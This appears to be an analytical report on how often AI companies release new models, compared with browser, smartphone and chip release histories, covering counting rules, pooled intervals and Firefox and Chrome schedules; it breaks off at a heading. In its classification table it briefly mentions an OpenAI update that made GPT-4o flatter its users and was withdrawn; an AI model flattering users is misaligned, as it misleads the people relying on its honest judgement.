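# Release pace in browsers, smartphones and chips as a baseline for AI models

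## What counts as a release, and how can release pace be compared?

Release cadence is how often a company or industry releases new versions of a product. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now release a new AI model every few weeks, and commentators often take this as a sign of unusually intense commercial competition. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* listed six versions in under a year and attributed the pace to both technical progress and intense competition. Web browsers, smartphones and computer chips have much longer release records, which makes them a useful baseline for judging that claim.

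Release intervals don't compare well across these products because the releases differ in kind. Google has released a new whole-number version of its Chrome browser every two weeks since September 2026, as Mason and Ravichandran announced in *Fresher features, faster fixes* (2026). That is about 26 times as often as Apple releases new iPhones, which it does once a year, and AI companies fall somewhere in between. But a Chrome version is a modest bundle of features and fixes that mostly installs itself, while a new phone has to be manufactured and bought. A new AI model can be anything from a retuned copy of the last one to the product of an enormous new training run.

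### Patch, refresh and generation

Browsers, smartphones, chips and AI models all have three kinds of release, which can be sorted by how deep the change goes. A patch is a small update that fixes faults and adds little or nothing new. A refresh is an improved version with the same underlying design. A generation is a version with a substantially new underlying design.

| | Patch | Refresh | Generation |
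|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | A Firefox "dot release" with bug fixes between numbered versions | An ordinary numbered version of Chrome or Firefox | Microsoft Edge in January 2020, when Microsoft replaced its own browser engine with the one in Chrome |
| Smartphone | A security update to the phone's software | iPhone 4s (2011): the iPhone 4's body with a faster processor and a better camera | iPhone X (2017): new body, new type of screen, face recognition |
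| Chip | Intel's 2018 updates to its processors' internal control code, against the Spectre security flaw | Intel's "14th generation" desktop processors (2023), a faster run of the 13th-generation design | AMD's Zen (2017), a new processor core |
| AI model | OpenAI's withdrawal, in April 2025, of an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |

The last row needs explaining. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman described the company's process to Kantrowitz. OpenAI first trains a base model on a very large body of data (pre-training). It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises solving problems, and finally works on the model's behaviour and usability. The company can repeat the later steps on the same base, and each result can become a product. Brockman called the model codenamed Spud, which became GPT-5.5, a new base.

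Version numbers are a bad guide to the size of an advance. Intel used the word "generation" for a refresh. OpenAI gave a new base model a half-step number, and if The Next Web is right that it was the first full retraining since GPT-4.5, then GPT-5 was a refresh in the sense used here, despite its whole number. Browsers get a new whole number for every routine version. In *Thunderbird too*, kripkenstein (2011), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, defended this practice, arguing that even a six-week update can break websites and add-ons, so a minor number would mislead people about the risk. This is a reader's comment and not Mozilla's official reasoning, but it is sensible to treat the number as tracking compatibility, which has little to do with the size of the advance.

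Release pace depends heavily on which layer is counted. OpenAI released six versions in under a year, so its releases were weeks apart. Over much the same period, its last two fully retrained base models came about fourteen months apart, according to The Next Web (GPT-4.5 appeared in February 2025).

Outsiders can't always tell which layer they are looking at, either. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internals when asked whether GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, was a new pre-train. He did say that it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics processors, which suggests a new pre-train but doesn't confirm one.

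### Release interval and lead time

The release interval is the time between consecutive releases in the same series. The lead time is the time from starting work on a version to releasing it. The two would be equal if a single team made one version at a time, but most large developers don't work that way.

Firefox in 2011 is the clearest case. Its maker, Mozilla, had just moved to fast releases, and many people misunderstood the schedule, so Johnathan Nightingale, the director of Firefox engineering, explained it in Mozilla's *Every Six Weeks* (2011). Each version got six weeks of development and then twelve weeks of testing, split between two channels called Aurora and Beta. New work stayed out of the test channels, which left many engineers free to start on the next version. With letters for successive versions, the schedule looks like this:

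| Weeks | In development | In Aurora | In Beta | Released at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | A | – | – | – |
| 7–12 | B | A | – | – |
| 13–18 | C | B | A | A |
| 19–24 | D | C | B | B |
| 25–30 | E | D | C | C |

Each version takes 18 weeks, but three are in progress at once, so a new one comes out every six weeks from week 18 onwards. In a steady state, the release interval equals the lead time divided by the number of versions in progress (18 ÷ 3 = 6).

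A single gap between two releases is weak evidence of a company's pace, especially just after the company has changed its process. The first Firefox under the new system arrived three months after its predecessor because the test channels had started empty and had to fill. Nightingale thought this had led many people to conclude that Mozilla was on a three-month cycle.

A company can therefore shorten the interval either by finishing each version sooner or by working on more versions at once. The second way takes more people (and in AI, more computing power) but doesn't require anyone to work faster. Chrome's latest change did both. *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026) gives dates for the "branch", when developers split off a copy of the code for final testing. Under the old plan, Chrome 153 would have gone from branch to general release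 in 29 days, with 28 days between versions. Under the new one, it took 22 days, with 14 between versions. The interval halved but final preparation shrank by only about a quarter, so neighbouring versions now overlap by eight days instead of one.

Users notice the interval between releases, but the lead time determines how old each release's contents are. Firefox still came out every six weeks in 2014, but Baron (2014) complained that code took 12 to 18 weeks to get from developers to ordinary users.

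As far as outsiders can tell, AI models also have long lead times. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, and OpenAI launched it about seven months later, in March 2023. He told Kantrowitz that Spud drew on "maybe two years worth of research". The first figure covers the wait after training and the second covers the research before release, so they shouldn't be averaged or compared with each other. But both are far longer than the few weeks that now separate OpenAI's releases. A model that appears three weeks after a rival's is therefore very unlikely to have been built in response to it, though the rival may well have affected the launch date.

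A lab or company can release a product to different groups on different dates. Under the published schedule, Chrome 153 reached a first group of users on 26 August 2026 and everyone else from 8 September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) is dated 23 April and includes a note that outside developers got access through the API a day later. Either date works for measuring intervals between releases, as long as the count uses the same one throughout.

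### Time-paced and event-paced release

In a time-paced release, the date is fixed and the version contains whatever is ready by then. According to Mozilla's draft description of the Firefox process, the company does not hold a release for a late feature; developers switch the feature off and try again on a later date. The only exceptions are urgent security and stability fixes. An event-paced release follows an event, such as the completion of a set of features or a move by a rival. *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023), a study of open-source projects, quotes a developer who said that a release usually comes when enough new features and patches have accumulated.

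The distinction comes from management research. Gersick (1994), in *Pacing Strategic Change*, found both kinds of pacing within one start-up, and Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The Art of Continuous Change*, applied the idea to product development. They interviewed managers and engineers at computer companies between 1993 and 1995 and compared three business units that had successful sets of products with three that did not. All three successful units replaced their products at predictable intervals of 12 to 24 months, and none of the others did. One successful unit, a maker of portable computers that the study calls Cruising, replaced each product after about four quarters (a refresh, in the terms used here) and the platform underneath after about eight (a generation).

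I would be careful with the causal reading.

The study defined success partly as being on schedule, which favors units with a fixed calendar. Its cases are more useful for showing how the two kinds of pacing mix. A software unit called Midas normally released a new core product every 24 months, but once broke that schedule to add a product to compete with a rival's. The extra product tied up staff and delayed the core one, salespeople struggled to explain the difference between them, and sales of the core product suffered. Cruising's managers were considering cutting their interval to nine months to move faster against competitors. A regular schedule therefore doesn't prove that competition is weak, since rivals can influence the choice of schedule.

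Time-paced releases are not necessarily fast. *Time-Based Release Management in Free/Open Source (FOSS) Projects* (Fitzgerald and Michlmayr, 2011) examines seven volunteer software projects that had adopted fixed schedules or were adopting them. Their release intervals ranged from three months for the office suite OpenOffice.org to 15–18 months for the operating system Debian. Fixed schedules mainly helped projects avoid long, unplanned delays. The compression program gzip, which had no such schedule, had gone 13 years between stable releases.

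Events can delay a release as well as speed it up. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach a critical threshold, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Pooling several companies

Many impressions of AI's release pace come from counting every company's releases together. The average time between releases in that count is called the pooled interval, and it behaves differently from any one company's interval.

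If a company releases a model every 60 days, its release interval is 60 days. If three companies each release models at that pace, together they release three every 60 days, so the pooled interval is 20 days. A fourth company at the same pace would lower the pooled interval to 15 days. Someone following the news would see the industry speed up because there are more companies, even though none of them is releasing models faster.

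For companies with different paces, the rule is to add the rates and turn the sum upside down:

$$I_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{I_1} + \frac{1}{I_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{I_n}}$$

If three companies release products every 30, 60 and 60 days, their pooled interval is 15 days, which is shorter than even the fastest company's. The effect is large in industries with many producers. Fifty phone makers that each released one phone a year would together release about one a week.

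The pooled average also hides bunching. If the three 60-day companies release on days 0, 2 and 4 and again on days 60, 62 and 64, the gaps are 2, 2 and 56 days, but the average is still 20 days. Such bunching is visible only in the individual release dates, and it might be a sign that companies time their launches against each other.

The same arithmetic applies within a single company. If a developer has a large model, a small model and a coding model, and updates each one every 60 days, it releases something new every 20 days on average. The Next Web's list of six OpenAI versions mixes series to some extent, because one of the six, GPT-5.3-Codex, belongs to a line of programming models.

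The pooled interval is still useful. It is roughly the wait between new models for a customer willing to switch to whichever is newest, and having many capable producers is itself a form of competition. But the interval can't show that any particular company is rushing.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of release pace has to look at releases at the same layer, count them in the same unit, and account for how much each one changes.

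Comparing releases at the same layer means comparing patches with patches, refreshes with refreshes and generations with generations. A Chrome version on a two-week cycle is comparable to a point release of an AI model, if it is comparable to any model release at all, and a new chip architecture is comparable to a newly trained base model. When a company won't disclose the layer, as with Astra, it is more honest to count both ways and report the range.

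A comparison uses the same unit if it compares one company with another, or one industry with another. If it compares companies, it must also use one product series from each. Comparing the pooled release interval of all AI developers with Apple's yearly iPhone releases breaks this condition, and usually the layer condition too.

The amount of change in each release matters because a company can release more often by putting less into each one. If developers switch from shipping 100 changes every 28 days to 50 changes every 14 days, they release twice as often but their output stays the same. Mason and Ravichandran say that each Chrome version is now smaller in scope, and present this as an advantage because a smaller release makes it easier to find what went wrong.

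This last condition is the hardest to meet. Chips have speed tests and AI models have benchmark scores, but browsers have no agreed measure of progress, and there is no common unit for comparing a 10% faster processor with a handful of new browser features. Within each industry, it is still possible to check whether releases got smaller as they became more frequent, or whether the total amount of change per year went up.

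## How often do AI companies release new models?

Published counts of OpenAI's releases range from 5 a year to 32 in 180 days, an annual rate about thirteen times as high. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) gives the lower figure and counts only flagship models, the most capable general-purpose models a company offers at a given time. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker* gives the higher figure and counts almost everything with its own name.

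Most counts show that releases sped up a lot between 2023 and 2025, but they differ on how much and on whether the speed-up continued in 2026.

### The published counts

Three counts of model releases go back to 2023. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) covers 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI). *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (Keenable, 2026) is a machine-generated report on an online tracker that lists 223 public language models from ten companies. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, repeats figures from a graphic that spread on X and covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

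Average days between releases:

| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic (新智元) | 73 | – | – | 18 (to September) |
| Seven companies, flagships (Segreto) | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 (first half) |
| Ten companies, all public language models (Keenable) | 17.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 (to July) |

These intervals are all pooled. The broadest count suggests that growth in releases had slowed sharply by 2026. The tracker lists 21 releases for 2023, 55 for 2024 and 84 for 2025, which are annual rises of 162% and 53%. It lists 55 for the first seven months of 2026, an annual rate of about 94, which would be a rise of 12%.

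Keenable's report also includes a much stricter count, limited to the 27 models that took the outright lead on one benchmark index. The average gap across the latest five record-setters fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

SwiftAlerts and Segreto both missed Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026. SwiftAlerts gives Meta zero releases in the year to June 2026, and Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025.

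*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on AI-written code, has a more careful list, covering 338 model releases between January 2025 and October 2026. It gives a source for each release, and the month wherever a source states it. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) give exact days. Wu, Li and colleagues checked their dates for current models against official pages. The exact dates match Kadam's months for the major models that the lists share.

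Here is the same year, July 2025 to June 2026, under SwiftAlerts' narrow rule and in Kadam's much broader table:

| Company | Flagships (SwiftAlerts) | All listed releases (Kadam) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 11 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 21 |
| Google (Gemini) | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 6 |
| Meta | 0 (should be 1) | 2 |

The counting rule changes the ranking as well as the totals. Anthropic released the most flagship models, but OpenAI released almost twice as many models overall because it sells each version in more variants. GPT-5 alone has four rows in Kadam's table within two months: the main model, the mini and nano sizes (which share a row), a "pro" version and a coding version.

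SwiftAlerts also applies its rule loosely. It excludes "point releases and minor checkpoints", but its list of qualifying models includes Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The six Anthropic models it counts are probably the five Opus models from 4.1 to 4.8 plus Claude Fable 5, and most of those six are refreshes.

### A count with one series per company

Comparing companies requires following one product series at each, which none of these counts does. Kadam's table makes that possible for 2025 and 2026. The count here includes only each company's largest general-purpose series on sale to the public. It excludes smaller sizes, coding-only models and versions that mainly use more computing power on the same model. It covers January to September in both years because the table stops partway through October 2026.

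| Company | All releases, 2025 | All releases, 2026 | Main series, 2025 | Main series, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 13 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Google (Gemini) | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Mistral | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 14 | 21 |

The main series got 50% more updates in 2026 than a year earlier, while the total number of releases fell slightly. Mistral, a French company, accounts for the fall; without it, the total rose from 40 to 46. A larger share of the releases in 2026 were therefore new versions of the companies' main products, but the companies were not releasing many more models overall.

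The counts are small, and a few depend on judgement calls. Anthropic's main series is Opus until June 2026 and then Fable, a more expensive tier added above Opus. Counting both series throughout would give 7 models instead of 5. OpenAI's main series is the numbered GPT models. Including o3, a separate reasoning model released in April 2025, would make OpenAI's count 4 in both years, so it would show no increase. One of xAI's five models, Grok 4.3, has no verified release date, but its place in the table puts it in spring 2026.

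### Generations and refreshes

Counting only whole-number versions gives very different results from the counts above. The dates below come from Segreto, Kadam, the companies themselves and *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), which lists release quarters for 53 model families.

| Company | Whole-number versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 March 2023), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) |
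| Anthropic | Claude 1 (14 March 2023), Claude 2 (third quarter of 2023), Claude 3 (first quarter of 2024), Claude 4 (May 2025), Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026) |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 (fourth quarter of 2023), Gemini 2.0 (fourth quarter of 2024), Gemini 3 (November 2025), Gemini 4 (October 2026) |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each now release a new whole-number version of their models about once a year, and there has been no general acceleration in these releases. OpenAI's interval between them shortened from 29 months to 13. Anthropic's got longer. Its first three whole-number versions were about half a year apart, and the next two each took a year or more. Google has released about one a year throughout.

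A whole-number version doesn't always mean a newly trained base model, as GPT-5 shows, so these dates are only a rough guide to generations in the sense used here. Anthropic's product page for the Fable series, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes Fable 5 as the start of the company's fifth model generation, but that is the company's own use of "generation".

The speed-up has come from refreshes of existing model series. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, 4.5 on 24 November, 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 4.7 on 16 April, 4.8 on 28 May, 5 on 24 July and 5.5 on 22 September. The gaps between these releases were 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. The interval roughly halved by spring 2026 and then stopped shrinking. Fable has been a little slower, with 84 days between Fable 5 and 5.1 and 69 between 5.1 and 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

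The gaps between releases in OpenAI's main series have shown no trend since GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Counted by calendar month, the gaps were 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 and 2 months.

Google's recent record shows how misleading a short window can be. Gemini 4 Neon, announced on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It replaced Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app less than seven weeks after Argon's release (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026). Neon scored one point higher than Gemini 4 Carbon, another recent Google model, on Artificial Analysis' index, and its price per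 token was 25% lower.

Four models in seven weeks is about one every two weeks, but before Argon, Google had not released a new large model for more than seven months, since Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February. If Argon, Carbon and Neon all count as flagships, the average gap between flagships from February to November is about 91 days.

Releases across the industry are also unevenly spaced. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) wondered in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* why the frontier seemed to have paused. Two weeks later, four companies released models within three days: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. August counts as a pause only under a narrow definition of which releases matter. Kadam's table lists at least 18 releases that month, though none from OpenAI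 or Anthropic.

### New entrants, more sizes and new names

Segreto calls the shortening of the industry-wide gap between releases "largely a composition effect" of more companies entering. Having more companies does make the gap shorter, but by his own figures it explains little of the decline since 2024. The average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in the first half of 2026 at Anthropic, and from 103 to 35 at OpenAI. Together, these two companies released a model every 55 days on average in 2024 and every 16 days in the first half of 2026, a 3.4-fold speed-up. For all seven companies, the speed-up over the same period was only slightly greater, at 3.6-fold (from 29 days to 8).

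New entrants matter more in counts that include Chinese companies. 新智元 counted 14 flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic between the start of 2026 and 22 September, or one every 19 days. Ten Chinese companies released at least 28 more in that time, shortening the combined interval to a little over six days. The article's headline uses the six-day figure.

Anthropic's releases sped up in good part because it added more model series. When it launched Fable 5, the future of Opus, its older flagship series, looked uncertain, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic kept both series. Between 5 February and 22 September 2026, it released a new Opus every 57 days on average, and a new model from either series every 38 days.

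Naming is harder to correct for, because OpenAI updated GPT-4 in 2023 without changing its number. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbots, lists four GPT-4 snapshots, labelled 14 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023 and 25 January 2024. OpenAI marketed the last two as GPT-4 Turbo, so counting by name gives at most two releases. Counting by snapshot gives four, an average of 106 days apart. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, when nearly every update of the main model got a new number, the average interval was about 65 days, around 40% shorter. This comparison is rough because nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a 2023 snapshot changed as much as a 2026 point release.

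The same problem still hides some releases. DeepSeek continues to put dates in the names of its updates, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. Wu and colleagues found that the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model on 25 September 2026, three days after launch, without changing the name.

With entrants, extra series and naming set aside, what remains is a speed-up of somewhat less than twofold at OpenAI and about twofold at Anthropic. OpenAI's main model went from a new version every three and a half months to one every two. For Anthropic, the comparison is between Segreto's 116 days for 2024 and the 57 days for Opus in 2026. That isn't quite like with like, because the 2024 figure mixes series. (On Opus alone the change would look much bigger, as Anthropic released no new Opus between Claude 3 and Claude 4, but in that period its newest flagships were models from the cheaper Sonnet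 series.)

The evidence of a speed-up is strongest for Anthropic. Its releases became more frequent by the narrow, broad and single-series counts, and less frequent only by the count of whole-number versions. The evidence is also strong for OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, but whether OpenAI sped up after 2025 depends on the counting rule.

### Companies that did not speed up

Mistral slowed down the most, from 15 listed releases in 2025 to 3 in the first ten months of 2026. Many of its 2025 releases were small models or updates to its coding and reasoning lines. It released few models in its largest series in either year. Mistral Large 3 appeared in December 2025, and a preview of Large 4 followed ten months later.

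Baidu went from five listed releases in 2025 to one in 2026, and Amazon from three to none. DeepSeek had about as many listed releases in both years but updated its largest model less often. It released the main V3.2 model in December 2025 and only a preview of V4 in April 2026, before the final V4 models came out in July and August.

In mid-2026, Google released a new version of its small, cheap Flash series every few weeks while its flagship Pro series stalled (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Google had expected Gemini 3.5 Pro in June and still listed it as "coming soon" in September. From May to early September it released four Flash models and no new Pro, so whether its pace looks fast or stalled in those months depends on whether Flash is counted. From January to September, it released as many models in total as in the same months of 2025.

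After Llama 4, Meta went a year without releasing a new general-purpose model. It then released Muse Spark in April 2026 and new versions of it in July, August and September.

### Does AI-assisted research explain the difference?

On 19 June 2026, Ethan Mollick (2026), a business school professor who writes about AI, suggested why some companies had sped up. He argued that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, companies that have such AI should release models, and the software around them, more and more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

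SwiftAlerts made its count to test this and found the pattern he described. From early 2023, Anthropic's yearly rate of flagship releases roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled. Google's rate was flat until a burst of releases in spring 2026, and DeepSeek's was steady. The proposed explanation is that engineers finish each model sooner because they use the current one to write its training and testing code.

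Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI is helping more with the company's coding and research. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to having AI agents write whole files. Anthropic says its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). According to an Anthropic report cited by 新智元, the share of AI research and development work that Claude could lead on its own rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 12% in May and 26% in August.

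Those numbers fit Mollick's suggestion less well than they seem to. The interval between Opus releases shortened mostly before May, while Claude's share was still small, and then stayed at about two months as the share doubled. The effect could be delayed, since models take a long time to develop. But if code output rose eightfold and the release interval only halved, something other than writing code, such as training time or safety testing, must be limiting the pace.

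The pattern also didn't last. From July to September 2026, Meta, xAI and Google (in its Flash series) each released a new version every month, faster than either OpenAI's main series or Opus. AI-assisted research may have spread to those companies by then, and Google said that AI agents working in loops had helped to refine Gemini 3.8 Flash. But a claim that predicts faster releases at two companies, and can also explain faster releases at the others, is difficult to test with release dates.

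Several other explanations fit the same data. SwiftAlerts itself lists more funding, better management and a decision to release more often. Segreto suggests a one-time switch from saving up improvements for a big annual launch to releasing them in smaller steps. The pace of releases would then rise sharply and level off, which is close to the pattern in the Opus dates.

A change in training methods could have made it possible for AI companies to release frequent updates alongside yearly whole-number versions. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on several capability measures sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models rely on reinforcement learning, a training step that companies can repeat on the same base model.

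In September 2026, during the week of four launches, CNBC reported business reasons for the pace of releases. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNBC report, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that all the companies were speeding up, partly because everyone was back from the summer holidays. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that developers were competing for shares of their customers' budgets and wanted to show that they were keeping up. According to the report, the pressure was especially strong on OpenAI and Anthropic because both were preparing to go public.

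Google's Flash and Pro series offer the most useful comparison because they come from the same company, with the same AI tools and the same rivals. Flash releases sped up, while Pro fell months behind schedule. Shao cites a Wall Street Journal report that Flash models need less computing power to modify, so several teams can try different approaches in parallel, and that Google discarded candidates for the new Pro because they improved too little on Flash. If AI-assisted research were the main influence on release pace, Pro should have sped up too.

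## How did browsers move from yearly versions to one every two weeks?

In the 2000s, a major browser typically got a new version about once a year, and sometimes much less often. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla now each release one every two weeks. The interval fell to six weeks in 2010 and 2011, to four in 2020 and 2021, and to two in 2026. The companies mostly gave engineering reasons for these changes, although the history looks like a race, with one company going first each time and a rival following.

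### Netscape, Internet Explorer and the slow years

In the first contest between browsers, Netscape and Microsoft each released a new main version every eight to ten months on average, which was quick for the time. Netscape released four between December 1994 and June 1997, and Microsoft released the first four versions of Internet Explorer between August 1995 and autumn 1997.

After Microsoft won the browser market, it slowed its releases. Internet Explorer 6 came out in August 2001, and Internet Explorer 7 followed more than five years later, in October 2006. In 2003 Microsoft planned to release new versions only as part of Windows, but it dropped that plan in February 2005, three months after Mozilla released Firefox 1.0. The timing makes this some of the better evidence that competition can speed up a release.

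Mozilla was also slow, averaging nearly 13 months between main versions from Firefox 1.0 in November 2004 to Firefox 4 in March 2011. In July 2010, Slashdot's *Google Schedules Chrome 6, 7, and 8 For This Year* put Mozilla's pace at two major updates a year and Microsoft's at one every 18 to 24 months. The figure for Mozilla was too high, since Firefox 4 arrived 14 months after Firefox 3.6.

### Six weeks, and the argument over version numbers

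Google launched Chrome in 2008 and by 2010 was releasing a new version about every three months. On 22 July that year, it announced that it would try to halve the interval to six weeks. Anthony Laforge, a program manager, wrote in Chromium Blog's *Release Early, Release Often* (2010) that Google wanted to get finished features to users sooner, make the schedule more predictable and take pressure off its engineers.

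The last reason holds even though more releases mean more deadlines, because missing one matters less. Laforge explained that when a feature was late under the old system, Google had three bad options: rush to finish it, delay the whole release, or hold the feature about three months for the next one. With a release every six weeks, the wait was short enough that holding a late feature became the normal choice. He compared the old releases to taxis leaving the Bronx and the new ones to trains leaving Grand Central Station. In this report's terms, Google was moving to time-paced release.

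Mozilla followed in 2011. It released Firefox 4 on 22 March, Firefox 5 on 21 June and Firefox 6 on 16 August. Mitchell Baker, then chair of the Mozilla Foundation, said that under the old process users had sometimes waited nearly a year for new features that were ready, according to Digital Trends' *Mozilla stands behind Firefox’s rapid release schedule*.

Many people suspected that the real purpose of faster releases was a bigger version number. When Google made its announcement, Chrome was at version 5 and Internet Explorer was at 8, with 9 on the way. A Slashdot reader recalled that Netscape had once skipped a number because Internet Explorer was ahead. Netscape did go from 4 to 6, but it had also abandoned the code meant for version 5. By March 2011 Chrome had reached 10 while Firefox was still at 3.6, and *Beyond Firefox 4.0* (Sufrostico, 2011), a reader's comment on LWN, called Mozilla's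 plan a marketing strategy. An LWN editor replied that the plan was to compete with Chrome by delivering features faster. People using the stable version of Firefox had gone close to a year without new features, while Chrome users kept getting them.

The accusation fits Mozilla better than Google. Google had given every main Chrome release a whole number from the start, and Laforge asked readers not to read too much into the numbers. Mozilla changed its numbering along with its schedule, going from 3.0, 3.5 and 3.6 to 4, 5 and 6. Another LWN reader pointed out that it could have used 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3. But Mozilla could have released every six weeks under either system, so marketing doesn't explain the schedule, even if it influenced the numbers.

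### How a fixed schedule works

The current Firefox process, as Mozilla's *Pocket Guide* describes it, goes like this:

1. Developers add new code to Nightly, a test version that Mozilla rebuilds every 12 hours.
2. Every two weeks, on a Thursday, Mozilla copies the code in Nightly to the Beta channel. Unfinished features can go along too, as long as they are switched off.
3. Beta spends two weeks settling down. Mozilla puts out three new builds a week for developers and early adopters, and mostly limits changes to fixes.
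4. Mozilla makes a release candidate and tests it. The following Tuesday it offers the new version to 25% of ordinary users, and on Thursday to everyone.
5. A week after the release, a planned dot release delivers smaller fixes.

The switches in step 2 make fixed dates practical. A developer can write a feature over several cycles, with its code inside the released browser, and turn it on when it works. If testing reveals a problem, Mozilla can turn the feature off without rewriting anything.

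Google works in much the same way. Chromium's *Release process*, written when Chrome was on a six-week cycle, describes experimental features running in Canary, the daily test version. When developers split off a copy of the code for release, they disabled the features that weren't ready, and could include them in the next copy six weeks later if they were ready by then.

| | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
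| Newest code | Nightly | Canary, then Dev |
| Wider testing | Beta | Beta |
| Ordinary users | Release, every two weeks | Stable, every two weeks |
| Organisations that need a slower pace | Extended Support Release, a new base once a year | Extended Stable, every eight weeks |

When a fix can't wait for the next scheduled release, developers can ask to copy it straight into Beta or the released version. Mozilla calls this an uplift. Uplifts are risky because the change gets less testing, and they take work because the older code may differ from the code the fix was written for. Mozilla now asks developers first whether the fix can wait for the next version, and then whether they could switch off the faulty feature instead.

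Since 2011, Mozilla has cut the interval between Firefox releases by two-thirds and the time it takes to develop and release each version by nearly three-quarters. A version now takes just under five weeks (two in Nightly, two in Beta and a few days of final checks), down from 18. Mozilla also has fewer versions in progress at once, having dropped the Aurora test channel in 2017, so the faster pace did not come from working on more versions in parallel.

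Frequent releases also depend on easy installation. Since 2008, Chrome has silently downloaded each new version in the background and switched to it when the user restarts the browser. Firefox's updates in 2011 were more intrusive, and new versions often broke people's add-ons, which was a large part of the backlash that Digital Trends reported. Mozilla reduced both problems in 2012. From Firefox 10 it treated most add-ons as compatible by default, and from Firefox 12 Windows users no longer had to approve each update in a system prompt.

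### Versions for organisations that can't keep up

In August 2011, an IT specialist at a large firm in Hong Kong told Mozilla's developers that an in-house web application used by more than 100,000 employees had stopped working in Firefox (dbp, 2011, *Please advice a way for us*). The specialist said nobody would pay to reopen a finished project for a new browser, so the easy solution was to support only Internet Explorer. The post put the life cycle of business software at about two years and asked for a stable branch that would get only security fixes.

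The replies were sceptical at first. One developer noted that the trouble had begun with Firefox 4, a product of the old, slow process. Boris Zbarsky asked how a stable branch would help a company that refused to update its application at all. Asa Dotzler, also of Mozilla, argued that the old schedule hadn't been much safer, because security fixes were less well tested than features and more likely to break websites. Zbarsky disagreed, saying that there was a real problem to solve and that Mozilla now accepted changes affecting websites that it would never have put into a maintenance update.

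Mozilla introduced the Extended Support Release in January 2012, based on Firefox 10. It changes its underlying version about once a year and otherwise receives mainly security fixes. When Firefox 160 came out in November 2026, the matching extended-support update was 153.7, according to Mozilla's *Milestones and key data for Firefox 160* (2026). An organisation using it had received seven rounds of fixes but still had the features of Firefox 153. The same page tentatively lists an update to a version based on Firefox 115, which dates from July 2023.

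Google and Microsoft added their own slower channels, both called Extended Stable, in 2021, with a new version every eight weeks. That interval did not change in 2026, so organisations on Extended Stable get new features no faster than in 2021, and now skip three versions at a time instead of one. In Google's announcement of the two-week cycle's launch, Mason and Ravichandran recommended the faster channel for most business users because it is the most secure.

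### Four weeks, with security fixes every week

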